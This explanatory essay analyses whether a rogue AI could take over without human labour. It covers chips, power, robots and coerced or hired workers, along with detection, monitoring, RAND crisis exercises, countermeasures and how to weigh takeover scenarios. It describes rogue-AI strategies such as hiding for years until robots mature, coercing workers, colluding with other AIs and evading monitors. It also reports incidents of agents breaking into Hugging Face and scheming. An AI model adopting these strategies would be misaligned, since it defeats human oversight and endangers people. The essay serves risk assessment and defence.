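Suppose a processor fails in a server that an escaped AI is renting. A driver has to bring a replacement from a warehouse, and a technician has to find the right rack and fit it. When the warehouse runs out, somebody has to make more, and very few companies can. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that one company dominates the supply of chips for the most capable AI systems. Another dominates their manufacture, and its factories need components from other firms.

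Those factories also need experienced staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI could do without them. Lee points to thousands of workers in Taiwan who know details such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

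Servers and chip factories both need electricity. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), large AI data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each and also rely on cooling, water and fast optical links. Power stations need operators, fuel and replacement parts, some of which contain chips. An AI therefore could not secure its supply of chips without also securing its supply of electricity, or the reverse.

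Without people, the power supply would probably fail long before the chips wore out. A power grid without staff would probably fail within days or weeks. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of an AI processor at about five to seven years. At an average of six, a rogue AI population running on 10,000 processors would lose about 1,700 a year, so it could shrink for years before it disappeared. An AI that killed everyone would therefore have to replace the power workers almost at once, but it might have years to learn how to make chips.

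### Living off what people left behind

One reply, based on this difference in timing, is that an AI could keep running on salvaged equipment. In this scenario, everybody is dead and one AI survives on a single computer with some solar panels and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more panels and processors from houses and data centres, and build more robots from scrap. Nobody is left to interfere, so the AI can take centuries to rebuild a chip industry. That industry could also be much simpler and less efficient than one people would pay for.

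The electricity is less of a problem than it sounds. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts at full load. A 400-watt solar panel that averages 15 percent of its maximum over the year supplies 60 watts, so the server needs

10,000 watts ÷ 60 watts per panel ≈ 167 panels.

An ordinary solar farm has thousands of panels. The AI would need batteries to run overnight, or it could switch itself off until morning.

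The robots are the weak part of this scenario. They would have to rewire the solar farm, move the servers and repair each other, using parts from factories that no longer operate. If both robots broke down before building a third, the AI would have no way to do physical work. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, removing the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 percent. Tractors, for example, make farmers far more productive but can't run a farm without them.

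AI Impacts adds that an AI would be betting its future on skills it had never tried. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid much more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. A reader complained that the post never really considers the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to make the problem easier. Salvage is one of these, and it will become more credible as robots improve.

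### What robots can do in 2026

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed a way to measure progress towards independence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if, together with its chips, factories, power stations and robots, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. She says current systems clearly lack the abilities this would take. She disagrees with Lee about how long that will remain true.

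Humanoid robots exist that can walk around and pick things up. Cotra says they are not very useful yet, and suspects that this is mainly because of their software. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot, while picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which human hands judge with a great many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, and therefore the data to train robots. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for the limits of cameras.

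Lee also doubts that humanoid robots are durable enough. A prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Suppose, to use invented figures, that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years they would be making about 10 million a year. But if each robot worked for only a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. An AI that relied on such robots would need enormous factories to maintain a modest workforce.

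Lee's experience as a reporter also makes him cautious. About six years before the debate, he wrote about small robots that delivered lunches at George Mason University and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profit margins held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

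A remotely operated robot doesn't make an AI less dependent on people, because a person still does the skilled part. Robots would also have to succeed at more than one job. Replacing servers should be among the easier tasks on Lee's list, since data centres have flat floors and rows of identical machines. Climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces are much harder. Robots could therefore take over the work inside a data centre while the AI still depended on people for everything the data centre gets from outside.

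Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might do without robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines, though this possibility is subject to the dispute over experiments described earlier. Both forecasts are informal judgements, and Lee has a good reason to distrust smooth trends in robotics. But his examples come from a period when AI was much less capable, and they may be a poor guide if Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle.

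They agree about the present, though, so the dependence argument is strong against any scenario in which an AI kills everyone now and keeps operating. It is weaker if the AI can delay the attack or find another way to get the work done.

### Waiting for the robots

An AI that values its future could wait until robots can do the work. Whether this is a good plan depends on how likely somebody is to catch it in the meantime. Suppose it would have a 30 percent chance of surviving without people if it attacked today, and a 90 percent chance if it attacked in ten years. With a 5 percent risk each year that somebody finds it and shuts it down, waiting gives it an overall chance of

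0.95¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.54, or 54 percent.

If the risk is 15 percent a year, the figure for waiting falls to 18 percent, and the AI would do better to attack at once. But judging by the evidence about robots, 30 percent is far too high for an attack today. If the true figure is 1 percent, waiting is better in both cases.

The AI would also have trouble knowing when to stop waiting. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. The AI might be just as unsure, because a full test would require removing the people.

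If an escaped AI has to wait until robots run mines and power stations, it can't attack within weeks, as it does in Yudkowsky's 2008 story. It has to stay hidden or seem trustworthy for years while paying for its computers and keeping up with newer models. The final attack could still come without warning, but people would have had years to watch robots take over this work and to decide what AI should control.

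### Keeping people at work

Alternatively, the AI could keep some people alive to work for it. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need to keep itself running. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. She wants researchers to track the number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, it needs someone at that mine who can do the 1 percent of the work that machines can't.

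AI Impacts similarly objects that persuading or enslaving everyone with the necessary skills is much harder than winning over a few chosen helpers, because the skilled people live in many countries and have no reason to share the same beliefs.

Mass killing would make this harder still, even if it left many survivors. Suppose the AI depends on ten machines and only three people know how to repair each one. If an epidemic kills half of humanity at random, the chance that at least one expert survives for every machine is

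(1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

If the epidemic kills 90 percent, the chance is about two in a million, although hundreds of millions of people would still be alive. The AI could improve these odds by recording what the experts know and then coaching other survivors, but it would have to record that knowledge before the attack.

For these reasons, an AI that relies on workers would want to do much less damage than the extinction stories describe, and the scenario becomes one in which it rules people instead of wiping them out. If it pays the workers, it has to preserve enough of the economy for their wages to buy something, and if it threatens them, it faces the enforcement problem from the Rotterdam example.

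### Growing in the open

The AI may not have to hide its industry, but Lee explained why hiding it would be difficult in replies to readers of his 2023 article. He was answering the claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports.

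These are good objections to a secret arms industry, but they don't apply to a company that openly builds robots and power stations with official approval. Cotra expects companies to want this. The chip manufacturer TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she foresees, so anyone who could automate chipmaking would profit. Lee is less sure, because he thinks chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and that the remaining workers deal with unusual faults using knowledge that is hard to write down.

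Governments would have their own reasons to encourage a robot economy run by superintelligence. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, writes that whoever builds one first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. She describes an intermediate step in which the AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Their work resembles that of the people with earpieces, but these workers have ordinary jobs and can leave.

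Planned Obsolescence describes how such growth might proceed in any sector. At "adequacy", machines can barely produce something without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and expects the production of chips, power and everything else AI needs to go through the same stages later. She thinks that by the end, every country would rely on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

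*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to machine industry in space, where robots would not need air or farmland. In the paper's account, dependence on people can decline in stages, but the project would take several decades to a century. For most of that time, the machines would still benefit from trade with Earth and might depend on it heavily.

In this version, the AI hires people through the normal economy. Mining firms, builders and electricians will work for any customer who pays, so the AI doesn't need to trick strangers into running errands. The earlier calculations about informants don't matter much, since the workers have nothing to report. People also start to depend on the AI, which leads towards the gradual handover described at the beginning.

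Lee argues that people should not put AI in charge of weapons and other key infrastructure. One of his readers suggested allowing repair robots only under the control of an operator on site, who might supervise up to ten of them. Another reader objected that it would be hard to detect a robot's secret connection to the internet. People could still choose to keep machines dependent on them, but a third reader pointed out that keeping AI out of the physical economy would mean giving up a lot of productivity. A country that did so would also worry about rivals that didn't.

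### Which versions need independence

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control for good. They argue that evidence for severe disruption is not evidence for any of these three outcomes. The dependence argument applies differently to these outcomes.

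The objection that an AI would still need human workers is most damaging to stories in which it kills everyone and then rules the planet. A lasting takeover doesn't require killing everyone. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly keep firm control of the world while it still needed people for important physical work. For as long as the takeover lasted, it would need either machines to replace those people or a reliable way to keep them working.

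*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI that doesn't care about its own survival could kill everybody and itself without any robots. It would still have to keep running until everyone was dead, which is why RAND's list of requirements includes operating without human support. AI Impacts adds that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seize resources and kill people. But a person could still give an AI the goal of killing people, as the maker of ChaosGPT did.

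An AI wouldn't need to manage without people to carry out a single destructive attack. It could kill people by blacking out a region or starting an epidemic, even if it stopped running when its own power failed. It also isn't safe to assume that current agents would hold back to preserve themselves. Some of those that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for the others, so losing power might not deter an agent like that.

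## Would people notice and stop it?

Most versions of the sabotage scenario take months or years, because the AI has to earn money, hire workers or wait for better robots. In principle, that gives people time to notice it. To stop it, they would also have to work out what was attacking them and find a response that did less harm than the attack. Researchers have studied these problems since 2025, mostly through interviews, simulations and role-play, because no such attack has happened.

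### What outsiders could see

Bollinger and colleagues asked how much people could learn about an escaped AI from open sources, without secret intelligence or help from AI companies. They used earlier research and interviews with 14 specialists to list 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave. They rated each trace on how feasible it would be to monitor and how useful it would be for detection, and gave five the top rating for usefulness.

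| Kind of trace | Feasibility of monitoring it |
|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates or defies its user | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low, but high if regulators can get the data |

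An AI copying itself onto other computers would be the most direct sign of the sabotage scenario, but it is the only kind of trace on the list with a low feasibility rating. Cloud companies could see much of the evidence, but other organisations currently look for this sort of danger.

Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting agents through network traffic. A capable agent needs a large model for each step of its reasoning, and a few cloud providers run most of those models, so the providers are a good place to look for agents that buy AI services. Watching them helps less against an AI that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

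The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 published transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though some of the rise could be due to more people using AI agents and posting about them. This kind of monitoring depends on users publishing what they see. An escaped AI might have no user, but its hired workers could post its messages, as the Wired reporter did after the flower-delivery job.

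Bollinger and colleagues judge this kind of monitoring "partially feasible". They don't think anyone could detect a loss of control as it happens, or with high confidence, from open sources alone, and they have not tested their methods on a confirmed case. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once the agent has proved useful, which may mean that the people best placed to notice something odd gradually stop looking.

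### Watching from inside the company

AI companies can read their agents' messages and reasoning, which outsiders usually can't, but this access did not help OpenAI much in July 2026. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, to conclude that they were probably its own.

OpenAI has since introduced a system, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), in which one AI monitors the reasoning of others and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the engineers already knew what that attack looked like when they built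 the system.

The September escape described in California's complaint left less room for error. If the complaint is right, the escape was detected, but the response was too slow.

Anthropic has tested whether its own monitoring can spot sabotage. According to Axios, the company ran 40 simulated attacks past the system ten times each. The system caught eight of them every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Axios reports that it caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour, but that figure seems to count every attack the system caught at least once. Over all 400 trials, the system must have caught between 23 and 47 percent.

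An AI that needs many suspicious steps gives a monitor many chances to catch it. But this helps only if the monitor's misses are random. If it missed an attack ten times out of ten, it probably doesn't recognise that kind of attack and might miss it again. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

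A company that notices a rogue agent then has to stop it. Axios points out that powerful systems run on many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. This should help while the agent depends on accounts its operator controls, but an escaped AI could have accounts of its own. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without regular authorisation. Such chips could reinforce restrictions on hardware sales, but countries would have to agree to require them, and older chips would remain in use.

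Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) lists several other incidents from about the same month as the Hugging Face disclosures. A Meta model breached an outside service after someone mistakenly gave it internet access, and Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Companies do find some such breaches, but the disclosures can't be used to work out what share they find, because unnoticed breaches go unreported.

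### Advising a president without knowing who attacked

If monitoring failed, governments might learn about a rogue AI only from the damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025 to test how officials might react. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president.

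In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

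The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

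The players suggested a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The exercise did not include hired saboteurs, who would probably make the attacker harder to identify. Investigators would find the saboteurs first and might well suspect a state, since European governments have already traced such recruits to Russian intelligence. The saboteurs' messages and payment records could eventually lead investigators to a different culprit, but perhaps not within a week.

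Even with a correct answer, a government might not know what to do. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that defence planning has a blind spot because it assumes human opponents. Two of them work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. All three think a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. The players in RAND's exercise had a similar problem, and wanted to better understand what such an AI might want and how to communicate with it.

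They also found that they lacked many practical capabilities. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could get companies to shut down only those machines. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most of the experts work for private companies. They also lacked backups for finance, food and health care, a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and communications that would still work if the AI had compromised the telephone network. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

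In two of the runs, the players also discussed what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise provides no evidence of how likely such an attack is, because its designers decided in advance that the AI would spread. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, not current or former officials, and none of them had to prepare. A real committee would have larger staffs and more time, but not necessarily better options, since many players thought an AI that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to counter.

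### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, examined some of the extreme options in more detail the following month in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat.

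The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would create electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much damage electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would do to the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken a pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses could also badly damage power grids, which would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option.

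Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though hospitals, banks and much else now depend on it. The aim would be to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. The US government could try to disrupt the routing of traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. However, stored copies of the records would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

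Cutting the physical connections would be even harder. There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks it is physically impossible to disconnect everything in the time available. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.

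His third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Programs he calls digital vermin would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to win might itself get out of control, but strict limits might cause it to lose. The hunter could, however, use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find.

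Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, that countries should plan a joint response before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important.

Vermeer considers an AI that might be able to function without human maintainers. The AI in the sabotage scenario is more vulnerable. It needs the internet to hire, instruct and pay its workers, so an internet shutdown would hurt it badly, although workers who already had instructions could still carry them out. It may also run on a few thousand processors at most. If investigators could find them, governments could cut the power to the buildings that house them. Vermeer excludes such local measures from his study but prefers them where there are specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to an AI that people have failed to stop for a long time.

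### Is a capable AI a powerful one?

Some critics think these scenarios underestimate society's existing defences. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power. An AI might know how to run a city's water supply, but it has no power over the water until someone connects it to the pumps or it breaks in. In their view, more capable systems do not automatically become more powerful, because institutions can decide how much access to give them.

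*AI as Normal Technology* treats controlling an AI as much more than giving it the right goals. Organisations can also audit and monitor the system, add circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong, and give it only the access its task requires. Engineers already use such methods with ordinary software. A rogue AI would have to get past these safeguards in many places, as well as its developer's safety team.

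Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. In the sabotage scenario, a bank can question a payment, a job site can screen its posts, and a water company can keep manual controls. These defences would also help against human criminals, so they are worth having even if no AI ever attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

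Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best against an AI that has to wait for permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Such agents can use hacking to turn capability into power. People may also hand over power too quickly. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to weaken the obstacles to AI adoption. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption has been slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far AI could change human life.

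Their optimism is also conditional. In the follow-up, they warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. This supports building defences but doesn't show that today's are sufficient.

### Protecting everything

Another RAND paper suggests that practical safeguards might hold even against a superintelligence. These include disconnecting important systems from the internet, shielding them from radio signals, limiting how much data can pass through a connection, and using encryption. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* summarises and criticises the paper, pointing out that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached machines that had no internet connection.

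The reply gives more weight to RAND's idea of requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of talking any one guard into breaking the rules. If it must persuade five guards at the same site, its chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Similar arithmetic showed earlier why an AI would struggle to keep 20 hired workers quiet. But the calculation holds only if the guards judge independently, and a convincing forged order might fool all five.

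There are also a great many sites to protect. If 10,000 sites each have five such guards and the AI tries every site, it has nearly a 10 percent chance of getting through somewhere. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so this plan would need

10,000 sites × 5 guards × 5 people = 250,000 people.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the reply's case for doubting that people could protect everything. It lists weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars among the things an AI might use. It suggests that an AI could kill 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, and frighten the rest into submission. Defenders would have to prevent this everywhere, because the AI could attack wherever they were weakest.

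That asymmetry is smaller than it seems if failed attempts have consequences. An AI that tried thousands of sites would set off many alarms, and the first few could lead people to its servers or warn the remaining sites. Killing 80 million people would also require far more than getting into one site. But attempts that nobody connects would do little to hinder the AI, so the sites would have to report them and share what they learn quickly.

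Hardening also takes time. According to the reply, RAND's approach could take years of repeated security reviews, which is too long if AI improves very quickly, and it needs support from political leaders who may not believe in the threat. Generous and colleagues note that governments have historically been reluctant to pay for protection against dangers that may never arise. The reply still calls the work worthwhile because good defences would protect against any hostile AI, including an open-weight model or one that someone deliberately set loose.

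### AI on the other side

The defenders would have AI too. Software companies can use it to find flaws in their code before release, and governments can give their defensive systems far more computing power than a rogue AI could rent unnoticed. Participants in every run of RAND's exercise thought that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI. If the rogue AI relied on an open-weight model, the defenders might also have models several months more advanced.

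*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* discusses an optimistic version of this argument, in which AIs that share human goals can fight for control as hard as rogue ones, so the larger side should win. The author doubts this because careful people would stop to check that each new system was safe, while a rogue AI might not. The same problem applies to hunter/killer AI. But the AI in the sabotage scenario starts with a few servers and little money, so the defenders could accept quite a large handicap and still be stronger. They would also need reasonable confidence that their own systems were trustworthy, which the optimistic argument assumes.

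Rogue AIs might also obstruct each other. If two want incompatible things, each has a reason to expose the other, or even to help humans against it. An AI that planned to wait years for better robots might attack before it was ready because a rival could act first. A premature attack would be more likely to fail and would alert everyone to the danger, though it could still kill many people.

However, two AIs with different goals could divide the world's resources instead of fighting, provided each trusted the other to keep the bargain. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes AIs in different jobs cooperating to remove human control, but presents this as only one of many possible paths. A lack of evenly matched rivals could also weaken the argument. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI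 2027*, the leading company's two main competitors are each a month behind. That gap might matter little at today's pace, but it could be decisive if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

The Hugging Face agents cooperated readily, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, so they are weak evidence of how rivals would behave. They may be better evidence of how an escaped AI that copies itself would behave, since it would deal mostly with those copies.

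## How much should a detailed story change anyone's mind?

Nobody has tested the sabotage scenario as a whole, so people often judge it by whether they can imagine it happening. Critics call the danger vague when the people who take it seriously offer no concrete story, but they reject a concrete story entirely when one detail looks far-fetched.

### Too vague or too specific

In 2014 MIRI asked readers of the forum LessWrong how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* repeats Yudkowsky's mail-order laboratory story and asks for alternatives that rely less on nanotechnology and use only what ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. MIRI wanted to help people prepare, and thought concrete pictures of doom would probably motivate them more than abstract arguments.

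One reader replied that this looked like a request for scary stories, and that a proper analysis would start with at least a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's need for energy and computers, and its motives. Another reader offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The parody is fair, because much of the AI's power in such stories comes from technology the author has assumed, and people might have that technology by then too.

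More detailed stories also drew criticism. By 2022 Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra had each described how an AI might take over, and critics accused all three of skipping the practical obstacles. Cotra had imagined AI scientists packing decades of innovation into months. The critics answered that researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did some seventy years ago, without any obvious acceleration in progress. In response to the new weapons in Yudkowsky's and Karnofsky's stories, they noted that the F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. They also doubted that an AI could win the human allies Karnofsky describes, because leaders such as Napoleon relied on personal presence and a record of success, and governments can freeze the assets of anyone who relies on bribes.

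These objections are stronger against some stories than others. The number of papers is a poor measure of discovery, and AIs might share results much faster than human laboratories. The F-35 comparison counts against a plan that needs a new weapon, but not one that uses existing means. A tasker who collects a parcel doesn't need to be loyal to the employer. The threat of frozen assets, though, is a problem for almost any AI that has to pay people.

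Nintil argues that writers should keep producing concrete stories but leave out every premise the conclusion doesn't need. The essay quotes Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2019 that toy examples were hard to connect with anything recognisably plausible. He also said that many AI researchers who heard a short version of the argument were unconvinced. Such readers have one less reason to dismiss a story if it doesn't involve nanotechnology.

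Nintil's author once thought AI would not be dangerous, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in an unpredictable world. Working through plainer scenarios changed that view, since speed and planning seemed dangerous enough. The 2023 vignettes' author became less worried after specialists commented on the drafts. Writing a detailed story can therefore teach its author something, even if it persuades nobody else.

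### Multiplying the links

Suppose a scenario has six links, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding if the ones before it have held. The chance that all six hold is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent.

At 50 percent each, the chance is under 2 percent. A story can therefore be improbable even if every step in it sounds likely.

A story should change someone's mind when it gives them new information about one of the links. Suppose a reader gives five of the links 70 percent each but gives the hiring of people only 10 percent, because it is hard to see how software would do it. Multiplying the six gives 1.7 percent. If a description of RentAHuman leads the reader to raise the hiring link to 90 percent, the total rises to 15 percent. A vivid account of the attack that adds no information about any link should not change the total.

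The figures must also take account of the earlier links. Suppose there is an even chance that future AI turns out to be very capable, so that each link has a 95 percent chance, or fairly limited, so that each has 45 percent. Taken alone, every link has a 70 percent chance. But the chance that all six hold is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

This is three times the earlier answer. An AI that has got through five links is almost certainly the capable kind, so its chance of getting through the sixth is about 94 percent.

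Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated Trump's chances at the later stages from his existing opinion of him, instead of imagining what he would believe after watching Trump survive the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that people forget other routes to the same outcome and are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

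He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that his figures did take the earlier stages into account and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times. But he recommends the method because it makes people think through the steps, and because businesses use it successfully to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. Businesses have an easier task because they can count how many people get through each step, and nobody has such counts for AI attacks.

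Alternative routes can raise the total a good deal. With three independent routes of six links each, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)³ ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent.

In the sabotage scenario, an AI might use hired people, hacked robots or commercial laboratories, but these routes are not independent, because all of them require a hostile motive and a failed human response. If the three routes share five links and differ only in the sixth, the total probability is 16 percent. If the motive has a 5 percent chance, adding more routes cannot raise the total above 5 percent.

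*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many routes to disaster can also mislead in the other direction, by making disaster seem too likely. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total of about 40 percent. If the true chance of each is 1 percent, the total is under 10 percent. A writer who overestimates each route by four percentage points would therefore overestimate the total by about 30.

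*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related complaint about listing what has to go wrong, which is that one could instead list what has to go right for people to be safe. If safety requires six things and each has a 70 percent chance, people have only about a 12 percent chance of being safe, whereas the same numbers would make disaster unlikely if all six things were required for disaster.

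The first list suits a single sabotage attempt. People can stop the attempt by breaking any one of its links, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong. But they would have to stop every dangerous attempt, so the second list becomes more appropriate over a long period.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first published in 2021). He estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess his premises. Carlsmith reports their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

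| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
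| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

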